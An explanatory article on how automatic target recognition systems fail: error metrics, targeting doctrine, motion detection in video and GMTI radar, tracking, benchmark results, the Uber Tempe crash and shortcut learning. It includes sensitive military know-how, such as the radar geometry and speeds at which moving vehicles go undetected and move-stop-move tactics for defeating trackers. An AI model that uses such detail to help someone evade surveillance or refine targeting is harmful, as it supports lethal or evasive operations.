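# Errors of machine vision in target recognition: why systems that find moving targets still miss, and where their errors fall

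## What a target recognition system does and how its errors are counted

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns them to classes, such as tank, truck or armoured personnel carrier. The data may come from an ordinary camera, an infrared camera that registers heat, or synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds an image from the echoes it collects along the path of a moving aircraft or satellite. Engineers have worked on the problem since the 1960s, and the technology has a lot in common with the driver-assistance systems that pick out pedestrians and lorries. According to Schachter's textbook *Automatic target recognition* (2020), military systems differ in that they generally have to work at much longer ranges and look for objects that do not cooperate. The main reason to use ATR is that modern sensors produce more video than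 anyone can watch. People also analyse video well only until they tire or lose concentration.

A target recognition system can miss a real target (a false negative) or report a target when nothing is there or the object is something else (a false positive). Either error can arise at several points between the sensor and the person who acts on the report.

### One vehicle, from sensor to decision

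A drone with an infrared camera might be watching a tank on a dirt road some kilometres away. Many times a second, the camera turns the scene into a grid of pixels, of which the tank fills a few dozen. The tank's exhaust is much hotter than the ground, but other parts may be the same temperature as the ground and fade into it. The dust behind the tank can also look like part of the vehicle. Along with the picture, the software receives the drone's position, height and speed, the time, and perhaps a terrain map and a laser range.

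The next step is detection. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the first chapter of Schachter's book, describes a basic design in which a fast first stage scans the image for anything that stands out and gives each spot a strength score. Many of these spots are clutter, meaning anything in the scene that is not a target but can produce a signal like one, such as a hot patch of ground or a gap between two trees. The first stage passes on only its strongest candidates because the second stage, the classifier, has limited processing capacity. The chapter compares two such first stages. To catch 95% of targets, one needs a list of 8 candidates and the other needs 64. If the classifier has time for only 20, some targets never reach it with the design that needs 64.

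Video also lets the software track objects by linking detections from successive frames into a track, a series it attributes to one object. When a tank passes behind a barn and a vehicle comes out on the other side, the software has to continue the old track or start a new one, and a wrong link can attach the tank's label to a tractor.

The classifier then works on the small patch of image around the detection. It rejects clutter and gives whatever is left a label from a predefined list. No such list covers every vehicle. Because the scores across the list must add up to one, a vehicle missing from it still gets a full set of scores, all for wrong labels unless the designers included an "other" label.

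The system outputs a report with a location, a label and a score. Schachter writes that most current systems keep a person in the loop, and that people still make the final decision. That person usually sees a different picture from the one the software processed. In the chapter's example, the software receives 120 frames a second at 14 bits per pixel, while the human viewer gets 30 frames a second at 8 bits, with graphics laid over them. A person checking a doubtful report may therefore have less information than the software had.

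### Four levels of recognition

The word "recognition" covers several tasks of rising difficulty. Self, Miller and Dixon (2005), in *Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets, Urban Operations*, set out the US Army's usual four:

- Detection: something in view makes the observer look closer, for instance by zooming in or switching to another sensor.
- Classification: the observer can tell the broad class, such as tracked or wheeled vehicle, human or other animal.
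- Recognition: the observer can tell the category within the class, such as tank or personnel carrier.
- Identification: the observer can tell the model, such as T-80 or M1A2.

Detection in this sense is a very weak claim. It carries no assumption that the object is of military interest, and Self and colleagues note that a number of false alarms typically come before a real one. (Other programmes use the same words differently. In one project on people on foot, "identified" meant that the system had established that a person was carrying a large weapon and not a length of timber or a farm tool.)

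A system that succeeds at one level may fail at the next, partly because each level needs more detail. The classic figures come from John Johnson, who in 1958 related human performance to the number of cycles, or pairs of light and dark bars, that a viewer could resolve across the target. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give his values for a 50% chance of success: 1.0 cycle for detection, 4.0 for recognition and 6.4 for identification. The number of cycles a viewer can resolve across a target is inversely proportional to its distance. On these figures, and ignoring haze, an observer who can just identify a tank at one kilometre can still detect it at more than six, but cannot reliably identify it in between. The figures are rough and describe human eyes. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition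 performance*, argue that the criteria are fundamentally flawed and give inaccurate predictions for many modern imagers. They propose a different way to predict success, but identification is still harder than detection.

The levels also depend on different details. A warm blob on cold ground is enough to detect a target but not to identify which tank it is. Sjaardema and colleagues describe a 1970 study in which observers had to make out the engine intakes and the position of the fuselage before they could name an F-100 fighter. Some ATR systems use a separate classifier for each level, so one can label an object "truck" while another labels it "T-72", which is a tank.

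Even a correct identification does not show whose tank it is. Self and colleagues state that none of their levels confirms allegiance, and NATO armies use the T-72 as well as hostile ones. The scheme does not work at all for people, because telling a combatant from a non-combatant takes a combination of clues and knowledge of the situation, which more pixels cannot provide.

### Counting the errors

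Suppose that testers show a system 1,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. The system gives each object a score between 0 and 1 and reports every object above a threshold, here 0.5. (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic easy.)

| | Reported as target | Not reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real target | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not a target | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The 20 missed targets are false negatives, and the 45 non-targets reported as targets are false positives. The detection rate, which computer-vision researchers call recall, is the share of real targets that the system reports (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it reports as targets (45 of 900, or 5%). Precision is the share of its reports that are right (80 of 125, or 64%). Accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right (935 of 1,000, or 93.5%).

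All four figures are true of the same system in the same test. A supplier could honestly advertise 93.5% accuracy, yet a soldier who acted on the system's reports would be wrong more than a third of the time. Accuracy is an especially poor guide when targets are rare. In this test, a system that never reported a target would still be 90% accurate.

Now move the threshold:

| Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False positives | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
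|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% | 95.1% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% | 93.5% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% | 81.5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 finds 20 more targets and adds 36 false positives, a bit under two for each target. Lowering it again to 0.2 finds another 15 and adds 135 false positives, or nine for each target. The ratio rises because the last targets found look most like clutter, and a lot of clutter scores in the same range. Accuracy is highest at 0.8, even though that setting misses 40 of the 100 targets. The best threshold depends on how much harm a miss and a false positive each do, which the table doesn't show. An analyst with time to check the detections might accept 180 false positives alongside 95 hits, the result at 0.2, but that would be very hard to defend if the detections were used to fire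 a weapon.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers developed in the 1950s to evaluate radar, plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The three rows are three points on this curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the system reports nothing, and ends at the top right, where it reports everything. A system that cannot tell targets from clutter gives a straight diagonal, while a good system's curve bends towards the top left corner. Changing the threshold only moves the system along its curve, so reducing both misses and false positives requires better software or data. People often summarize the curve by the area under it, but curves with different shapes can have the same area, so two systems with equal scores may perform differently at the low false-positive rates that matter most to a user.

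*Definitions and Performance Measures* warns that the curve describes performance on the test set, and that the same threshold is not guaranteed to give the same error rates on new data.

Error counts also depend on how testers choose to count. At 30 frames a second, a single rock can produce 30 false alarms every second, and testers have to decide whether that makes one error or thirty. If a military truck is a target, they also have to decide how to score the civilian version of the same truck. One common answer is a "don't care" class, whose members don't affect the score whether or not the system reports them. If civilian trucks go into that class, mistaking one for a target doesn't count as an error. Open country has no natural number of "non-targets" to divide by, so testers often give false alarms per square kilometre, per frame or per hour instead. The chapter calculates that verifying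 a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre would mean establishing the truth about every object in an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

### Box overlap and mean average precision

Many modern detectors are neural networks that draw a box around each object and label it. Researchers usually grade them by mean average precision, and for that they first need a rule for when a box has found the vehicle. The standard rule is intersection over union (IoU):

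IoU = area that the predicted box and the true box share ÷ total area that the two boxes cover

Identical boxes score 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A detection commonly needs a score of at least 0.5 to count as correct. Say the true box around a tank measures 100 by 50 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 6,800, which gives a score of 0.47. Although the detector found the tank, the result is counted as both a false positive and a miss. For a distant tank of 10 by 5 pixels, an error of two pixels sideways and one down has the same effect. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) says that the 0.5 limit in the PASCAL VOC benchmark was deliberately set low because the reference boxes are themselves inexact. COCO, another widely used benchmark, averages the results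 over ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95.

Oksuz, Cam and colleagues (2018), in *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)*, describe the remaining steps. For each class, the evaluator gradually lowers the confidence threshold and plots precision against recall. Average precision is the area under that curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes. For example, suppose there are four tanks and the detector draws five boxes. In order of falling confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, and the fourth tank is missed. Precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three hits, the missed tank counts as 0, and the average is 0.69.

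Adding a hundred more wrong boxes at the bottom of the ranking leaves the average precision at 0.69, because recall has stopped rising and the curve gains no area. But an operator who set a low threshold would see all hundred.

Average precision sums up performance over many thresholds, but a system in the field runs at only one. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats it as a way to compare algorithms that gives fairly little information about how a particular configuration will perform. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), on a detector for British mammals, reports an mAP of 0.984 at the 0.5 limit and also gives the threshold behind its precision and recall figures (0.62, the best balance between the two). It suggests a threshold of 0.75 to 0.85 for users who cannot tolerate false positives.

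A single figure also doesn't distinguish one kind of mistake from another, as *Measuring the Utilization of Public Open Spaces by Deep Learning* (2020) points out. A loose box around a real tank and a neat box around a bus labelled "tank" are both false positives, though they are hardly comparable in an attack. Detectors also generally do better on large objects, which is why COCO has separate scores for small, medium and large ones. A vehicle seen from far away counts as small.

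### Deliberate and dynamic targets

How much these errors matter depends on how the target was selected. US doctrine distinguishes deliberate from dynamic targeting. In deliberate targeting, planners already know that the target exists. They compile a folder of intelligence and legal information on it, check it against the rules and plan an action, according to the US armed forces' joint manual, *JP 3-60* (2018). The US Air Force manual *Targeting* puts this work at roughly 72 to 96 hours in advance. Dynamic targeting handles targets that turn up too late for the plan, and it may have to be completed within minutes. Under the joint manual, the same general standards of diligence apply to both, but a dynamic target may be described in less detail before the attack.

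Planned missions typically attack fixed sites, and dynamic targets are often moving. But the Air Force warns against equating planned with fixed or dynamic with moving, since planners can schedule an attack on a mobile target and a building can suddenly become an urgent target. The categories differ in timing, though even that distinction can be unclear. *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting*, an article on a field artillery website, discusses how to classify a target that planners had selected but that a sensor then found and an unassigned weapon struck.

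Vision software is used mainly for dynamic targets. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which draws on conversations with former military officials and others, reports that military AI is at present mostly designed to help identify unknown or moving targets rather than static ones already on a list. This is one press account, but it fits the task, since nobody needs a detector to find a barracks that has been on file for years. If the file is wrong, the mistake was usually made before the image was taken. Reviewers can still use software on static targets, for example to compare old and new satellite pictures of a planned target and look for changes.

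The best-known American effort is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Maven's computer-vision models find and label possible targets in live drone and satellite feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Maven Smart System is a separate platform that runs on Palantir software, and US forces used it in the 2026 war in Iran. It shows each detection in a yellow box on the user's screen, alongside many other sources of data. The user can check the label, compare the aircraft or weapons within reach and order a strike from the same screen.

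## How movement reveals a target, and when it does not

A vehicle that blends into the ground in a still picture often stands out when it moves. Cameras and radars both use this, but they miss different vehicles because a camera picks up movement across its view most easily, while a radar measures movement towards or away from it.

### Movement in video

A single frame contains almost no information about movement, so the software has to compare several. Suppose a fixed camera films a tank from the side at 30 frames a second, and each pixel covers 30 cm. The tank is then about 20 pixels long, and at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) it moves about one pixel per frame.

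The simplest method, frame differencing, subtracts one frame from another and marks every pixel whose brightness has changed by more than a set amount. Between the first frame and the third, the tank moves two pixels. If its side is evenly bright, only two columns of pixels at the front and two at the back change, because the 18 in between show tank in both frames. The software therefore finds two thin strips rather than a vehicle. At walking pace the tank moves about a sixth of a pixel per frame, which can be lost in the camera's noise. Comparing frames a second apart makes the movement detectable again, but it also allows more time for everything else in the scene to change.

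Background subtraction compares each new frame with a model of the empty scene. The model can be as simple as the average or median brightness of each pixel over the last few minutes. If a stretch of road usually has a brightness of 100 and a tank's side has 140, the whole tank stands out, including the middle. In 1999, Stauffer and Grimson proposed a version that can store several typical values for each pixel, so a pixel that alternates between leaf and sky can count as background in both states.

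Optical flow estimates where each point in one frame has moved to in the next. These movements can be drawn as a field of arrows, and a group of arrows that differs from its surroundings suggests a moving object. In *Moving Objects Detection with a Moving Camera*, Chapel and Bouwmans (2020) compare three methods for fixed cameras. They describe frame differencing as easy to build but too sensitive to disturbances, and optical flow as more robust but too slow for real-time use. They consider background subtraction the best compromise.

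Frame differencing, optical flow and background subtraction all have trouble with a target that stops. The first two lose it at once. Background subtraction keeps detecting it for a while, but its model of the background has to keep updating as the light changes, so a parked tank gradually becomes part of the background. When the tank drives off, the software may detect two objects, the tank and the patch of bare ground where it stood. Chapel and Bouwmans call the second a ghost.

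Newer methods have not removed this difficulty. In *Thinking from Another Side of the Box*, Lambert, Piérard and colleagues (2026) take a single line of pixels and lay its successive states side by side, so that one image shows how the line changed over time. A still background appears as parallel streaks, and anything that moves across the line breaks them. They trained a neural network on such images and tested it on CDnet 2014, a standard collection of videos for background subtraction. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.937 out of a possible 1. Yet in one of their thermal videos, a person who stops moving no longer breaks the streaks and merges into the background. A person who crosses the line twice also looks the same as two people who each cross it once.

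The software can also raise a false alarm when something harmless moves. Swaying branches, waves and moving shadows can all cause this, as can a cloud that passes over the sun and changes the brightness of a whole field. A low frame rate makes such changes look more abrupt. The software can learn to ignore a patch where leaves always move, but it may then also ignore a vehicle that drives through that patch.

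A moving camera makes a moving target much harder to find because the whole scene shifts. In this example, with the tank three kilometres away, turning the camera a tenth of a degree moves the picture by about 17 pixels, while the tank itself moves one pixel per frame. The usual remedy is to estimate the camera's motion, line the frames up and look for whatever still moves. *Deep Learning for Robust Motion Segmentation with Non-Static Cameras*, a 2021 paper, notes that frame differencing struggles with alignment errors, especially when the camera moves. Even if the ground is perfectly aligned, parallax remains. As a drone flies past a tower, the top of the tower shifts against the ground behind it, just as a moving object would.

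The tank's direction of travel matters too. If it heads straight for the camera from three kilometres away, its image grows by only about 0.3% a second, or less than a tenth of a pixel. A radar in the same place would measure the tank's full speed.

### Movement in radar

A radar sends out radio waves and compares the frequency of the echo with the frequency it sent. An approaching vehicle raises the frequency and a receding one lowers it. This change is the Doppler shift:

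f = 2v/λ

Here v is the vehicle's speed along the line of sight (its radial speed) and λ is the wavelength. The factor of two is there because an approaching vehicle shortens both the outward and the return path. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a vehicle coming straight towards the radar at 10 m/s gives a shift of 2 × 10 ÷ 0.03, or about 667 Hz. If it travels at an angle to the line of sight, only part of its speed counts, namely the speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle:

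| Angle to the line of sight | Radial speed | Doppler shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 m/s | 667 Hz |
| 45° | 7.1 m/s | 471 Hz |
| 75° | 2.6 m/s | 173 Hz |
| 85° | 0.87 m/s | 58 Hz |
| 90° | 0 m/s | 0 Hz |

The vehicle's speed is the same in every row. For a stationary radar, bare ground has no Doppler shift, so even 58 Hz might be enough to separate the vehicle from it, though branches in the wind also produce small shifts. When the radar is on an aircraft, the ground moves relative to it. A side-looking radar's beam has some width, so the aircraft is approaching the ground at the beam's front edge and moving away from the ground at its back edge. The ground echoes therefore spread over a band of frequencies, and a slow vehicle's echo falls inside it.

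The edge of the band sets the minimum detectable velocity, which is the radial speed below which the radar cannot separate a moving target from the ground. Richards (2011), in *GMTI Radar Minimum Detectable Velocity*, derives it for a radar with a single receiving point. (GMTI stands for ground moving-target indication, the radar mode that looks for moving vehicles.) For a radar that looks sideways, the result is short:

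minimum detectable velocity = aircraft speed × sin(beam width ÷ 2)

For a radar with a beam two degrees wide on an aircraft flying at 100 m/s, the minimum detectable speed along the line of sight is about 1.75 m/s, equivalent to 116 Hz at the 3 cm wavelength. The vehicle travelling at 85 degrees to the line of sight produces only 58 Hz, so it is lost in the ground clutter even at 36 km/h. Ignoring the downward tilt of the beam, any vehicle at that speed is hidden if its course lies within about 10 degrees of a right angle to the line of sight, which covers one in nine possible headings. At 3 m/s, the speed of a vehicle moving carefully over rough ground, about 40% of headings are hidden.

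In this sideways geometry, neither the distance to the target nor the aircraft's height changes the minimum detectable speed. Since the antenna fixes the width of the beam, Richards concludes that flying more slowly is usually the most practical way to detect slower targets. A forward-looking radar follows a different formula and often has a lower minimum, but it measures almost no radial speed for traffic that crosses the aircraft's path. If all the traffic of interest runs that way, looking sideways may be better despite the higher minimum.

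A single figure for minimum detectable velocity can mislead a buyer. Sandia's *On minimum detectable velocity* (2019) makes this point about comparisons between radars in general. The terrain also matters because, according to *Clutter in the GMTI range-velocity map* (2009), the apparent movement of stationary ground depends on the three-dimensional shape of the land as well as the radar's motion and orientation.

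Fast vehicles can also disappear, because many radars measure movement by comparing the echo of one pulse with the next. At 1,000 pulses a second and a wavelength of 3 cm, a vehicle approaching at 15 m/s covers half a wavelength between pulses. Each echo then arrives in phase with the last, as it would from a parked vehicle. Designers deal with these blind speeds by varying the interval between pulses.

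The Doppler shift also does not show what type of vehicle is moving. A tank and a milk lorry on the same road at the same speed give the same shift. More detailed radar measurements can sometimes help tell them apart.

### From detections to tracks

To link detections into a track, the software uses the track's recent positions and speed to predict where the vehicle should appear in the next frame or radar sweep, then looks for a new detection near that spot. When there are several tracks and several detections, it looks for the pairings that fit best overall. A detection that matches a track updates it, and one that matches no track may start a new one. The software ends a track that goes too long without a match.

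The designer has to decide how long the software should keep a track without a new detection. If it drops tracks quickly, a tank that passes behind a few trees is treated as a new object when it reappears, and the old track's label and route don't automatically carry over. If it waits, the area to search keeps growing. After ten seconds without a detection, a vehicle that was doing 10 m/s could be anywhere within about 100 metres of its last known position, and in traffic there may be a dozen others in that circle. Misses also tend to come in runs, so long gaps are more common than you would expect from the detector's average miss rate.

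Two tracks can also swap. When a tank and a lorry meet at a junction, their predicted positions almost coincide, and the software may continue each track with the other vehicle. An operator who identified the tank a minute earlier is now following the lorry under the tank's label. Nothing on the screen need look wrong, because both tracks continue smoothly. (An adversary can also provoke such errors on purpose.)

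Drivers who know about minimum detectable velocity can exploit it by stopping or crawling for a while and then accelerating. In *Tracking evasive move-stop-move targets with a GMTI radar using a VS-IMM estimator* (2003), Kirubarajan and Bar-Shalom point out that an ordinary tracker loses such targets because it has no model for a stopped vehicle. Their tracker, which they demonstrated in simulation, adds a "stopped-target" model when the vehicle's estimated speed falls below a threshold, so it can maintain the track without new detections. In practice, it is hard to know when this model applies. *Efficient data association for move-stop-move target tracking* (2008) explains that a missing detection may mean either that the target has stopped or that the radar failed to detect a moving target. If the tracker wrongly assumes a stop, it holds the track in place while the vehicle moves away.

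Sandia National Laboratories describes another solution, a radar mode under development that turns one stream of data into both a moving-target map and a series of SAR images. The map shows a vehicle while it moves fast enough, and the images show it once it has stopped. According to Sandia, the combination can follow a vehicle through every phase of its motion, including stops.

How long a track must last depends on its purpose. *Detecting Moving Targets in SAR Via Keystoning and Phase Interferometry*, an undated paper from the American research organisation MITRE, states that attacking a moving target requires several minutes of continuous, unambiguous tracking. It adds that conventional radar trackers typically drop or confuse tracks after a short time.

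### Small moving objects in recent tests

Distance makes targets harder to find and to tell apart. A target that covers only a few pixels has little shape or texture, so the software has to depend more on movement for both tasks. *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (Kondo, Ukita and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition to track birds in drone video, where both the camera and the birds move freely. The dataset has 211 videos with 108,192 frames and 2,240 individually tracked birds, most of them smaller than 32 by 32 pixels.

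The organisers scored each system from 0 to 100 on a measure that combines finding the birds with keeping their identities apart. They based it on the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes because the usual overlap score penalises small targets heavily. The organisers' baseline scored 9.90 and the winner 50.59.

| | Basic system | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 9.90 | 50.59 |
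| Precision | 81% | 80% |
| Recall | 9% | 53% |
| Birds mostly lost | 91% | 37% |

The two systems were about equally likely to be right when they reported a bird, but the basic one missed nearly all the birds, and precision does not measure misses. Even the winner "mostly lost" more than a third of the birds, which by convention means that it followed each of those for less than a fifth of the bird's time in view. Precision and recall here are averages over strict and lenient limits on how close a detection must be.

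A large part of the improvement came from linking the detections better. On a separate set of test videos, the winning team kept its detector and changed only the rules for matching, which raised its score from 44.20 to 55.21. A small, fast bird can move so far between frames that its old and new boxes do not overlap, so a tracker that looks for overlap finds no match. The team enlarged the boxes, took the distance between them into account and smoothed the estimate of each bird's direction. Another team's score fell from 42.00 to 8.68 when it replaced its tracker with a different published one.

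One team in the competition had so many false positives from power poles in urban scenes that it trained a second detector on a set of images, about two thirds of which contained power poles. It then kept only the detections that both models supported. False positives fell from 19,091 to about 7,600, while recall hardly changed, going from 47.8% to 47.5%. Another team's tracker got worse when the camera moved quickly, so the team corrected for this by estimating the shift between successive frames.

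These scores do not carry over directly to military vehicles. The competition was harder in one respect, because birds fly in flocks and change direction abruptly in three dimensions, while a lorry mostly stays on the road. It was easier in another, because the systems did not have to identify the species. The organisers labelled every target "bird", since even human annotators had trouble telling the species of such small birds.

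A distant target in infrared video may be only a warm dot. Researchers often test detection systems on two video collections, DAUB and IRDST. *Bidirectional Temporal Information Propagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) uses 10 DAUB videos for training and 7 for testing, and 42 IRDST videos for training and 43 for testing. The seven DAUB test videos contain many frames but very few different scenes, so a high score on them is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

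Camera movement also causes errors. *Decoupled Motion Representation Learning for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) presents a system that estimates the movement of the whole scene separately from that of the target. In its example images, methods without this separation either miss the real target or mark background as a target when it only seems to move because the camera does. The system's developers chose these images, which illustrate the problem but are weak evidence of how common it is.

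The usual measures of infrared target detection can hide how many false alarms an operator would face. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) explains that the standard false-alarm rate divides the total area of false detections by the area of the image, which can undercount small false detections. In one comparison in *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025), fourteen detectors ranged from about 41 to 273 false pixels per million. On an image of 640 by 512 pixels, the highest rate comes to about 90 false pixels. These could be a single patch of warm cloud, which would give the operator one alarm, or ten separate false targets of nine pixels each, which would give ten.

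### Drones and birds

Movement reveals little about a target's identity, and small drones are the clearest example. A motion detector pointed at the sky reports both drones and birds. *EGD-YOLO* (2025), which presents a detector for distinguishing them, describes both as small and erratic in flight, so the path of a moving dot does not reliably distinguish them either. Infrared helps in the dark, but their heat signatures overlap. Confusing the two may send guards to respond to a flock of birds or let a drone enter a restricted area undetected.

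*EGD-YOLO* was an entry in the VIP Cup 2025, an engineering contest that supplied paired visible and infrared video with added distortions. The contest scored both accuracy and continuity of detection, and required fewer than 15 missed frames. Combining the two kinds of image should help, since a drone that fades into a dark hillside in one may be visible in the other, but the images have to line up. *AVID* (2026) is a dataset of tiny aerial targets that includes bird and drone material from the contest, and its image pairs are only weakly aligned. If a drone is five pixels wide, an offset of the same size is enough to pair it with empty sky in the other image.

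Realistic training footage is scarce, partly because drone flights need permits and particular conditions. *Improving Small Drone Detection Through Multi-Scale Processing and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes a system trained on images with extra drones and birds pasted in. The system finished in the top three of the 2025 Drone-vs-Bird challenge, a competition on long-distance video. *SimD3* (2026) uses entirely computer-generated scenes containing drones, birds and weather such as snow at increasing strength. In some scenes the birds have no label, so a detector learns to treat them as background. That should reduce false alarms from birds, but it could also teach the detector to ignore drones that look like birds.

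### The Tempe crash

A fatal road accident shows what can happen when a system detects a moving object but cannot classify it consistently. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

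The software predicted each object's path from its previous positions and the typical goal for its label. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was generally to continue along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

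| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
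| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The car, travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until it hit her. For more than four of those seconds, every prediction placed her outside the car's path. She was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed its label for her, it lost the earlier positions that would have shown this.

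Even when a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, as at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles. It never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB says the design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed, but only if it had continuously classified them as a pedestrian.

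At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, as designed. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The designers accepted that the car would also react more slowly to real hazards, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in. That person had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h).

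The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment among the contributing factors. The tracking errors were thus one of several failures that led to the crash. The Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of the woman's movement, the Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed, so they probably overstate the braking system's performance somewhat.

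After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes.

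## What a classifier learns from its training images

The software in the Tempe crash tracked a pedestrian for more than five seconds but never labeled her correctly. In most current systems, a neural network assigns the label using a large set of numbers rather than a definition of a pedestrian or a tank. Training adjusts these numbers until the network correctly labels a collection of example images.

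### From pixels to class scores

The network receives an image as a grid of brightness values. Its first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter is a grid of numbers, perhaps three by three, and at each position the network multiplies those nine numbers by the nine brightness values beneath them and adds the results. A filter with positive numbers on the left and negative ones on the right gives a high output wherever a bright area meets a darker one to its right, so it works as an edge detector. Later layers apply filters to these outputs and respond to larger patterns, such as a texture, a row of wheels or a gun barrel. These patterns emerge in training without engineers choosing them.

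By the last layer, the network has reduced the image to a list of features, each a number for how strongly some pattern appears. It calculates a score for every class:

class score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + ...

A final formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all classes

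With a score of 3 for "tank" and 1 for "truck", the network gives 88% for the tank and 12% for the truck.

This describes a convolutional network. Many newer systems use a vision transformer instead. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes this design as turning the whole image into a sequence of coded pieces and working out how they relate to one another. Both designs take in every pixel, and neither has a built-in marker of where the vehicle ends and the ground begins.

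Training starts with weights and filter values that have not been fitted to images of tanks and are often random. For each example, the software calculates a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. It then shifts every weight and filter value slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over many thousands of examples. The penalty depends only on the label and the probability, so if a patch of grass helps to predict the label, training strengthens the response to grass just as it would to a turret.

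### Tanks on sand, trucks on roads

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) popularized the term and defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions.

Suppose a training set contains 500 images of tanks, all on sand, and 500 images of trucks, all on roads. A turret is visible in 450 of the tank images, and something on the load bed looks like a turret in 50 of the truck images. A rule based on the turret gets 900 of the 1,000 images right, while a rule based on the sand gets all 1,000.

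A real network mixes its clues. Say it counts the turret as +1 if present and −1 if absent, and the ground as +3 for sand and −3 for road. The sum is the lead of "tank" over "truck":

| Image | Turret | Ground | Lead of "tank" | Probability of "tank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank on sand | +1 | +3 | 4 | 98% |
| Tank on sand, turret hidden | −1 | +3 | 2 | 88% |
| Truck on road | −1 | −3 | −4 | 2% |
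| Tank on road | +1 | −3 | −2 | 12% |
| Truck on sand | −1 | +3 | 2 | 88% |

The classifier labels the first three rows correctly, though it gets the second right only because of the sand. It mislabels the last two with high confidence. If the developers test on images held back from the same collection, they will never see a case like the last two and will report an excellent result.

Longer training does little to correct this. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the gap between the probability of the correct label and 100%. At the start, the network gives each class 50%, so the gap is 50 points. Once the ground has its weight of 3, it alone raises the probability of the correct label to 95%, and the adjustments that could teach the network about turrets shrink to less than a tenth of their original size. More images of tanks on sand don't help, but a few images of tanks on roads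 would. In this example, the penalty for a tank on a road is more than a hundred times the penalty for a tank on sand.

### The story of the network that learned the weather

A well-known anecdote describes almost the same failure. The US Army trains a neural network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them, and it works perfectly until it fails on new pictures. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to distinguish the weather instead of detecting tanks.

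There is no good evidence that the tank story is true. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus told it in 1992 as an episode from the early days of neural networks. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who collected many versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, found that they disagree on basic details, including which photographs were the sunny ones, and found no report of the experiment. The most likely origin is a recollection by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. He remembered standing up after a 1960s talk about a network that detected tanks and suggesting that it might simply be separating a bright picture from a dim one. If so, people who retold the story turned a question from the audience into an experimental result.

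The mechanism is real all the same, and researchers have since documented it properly.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

Another popular example, a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, did exist, but its flaw was deliberate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, trained it on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, to test whether people would notice the flaw when shown which pixels the network had used. The example shows that a network will take such a shortcut, but not how often this happens by accident.

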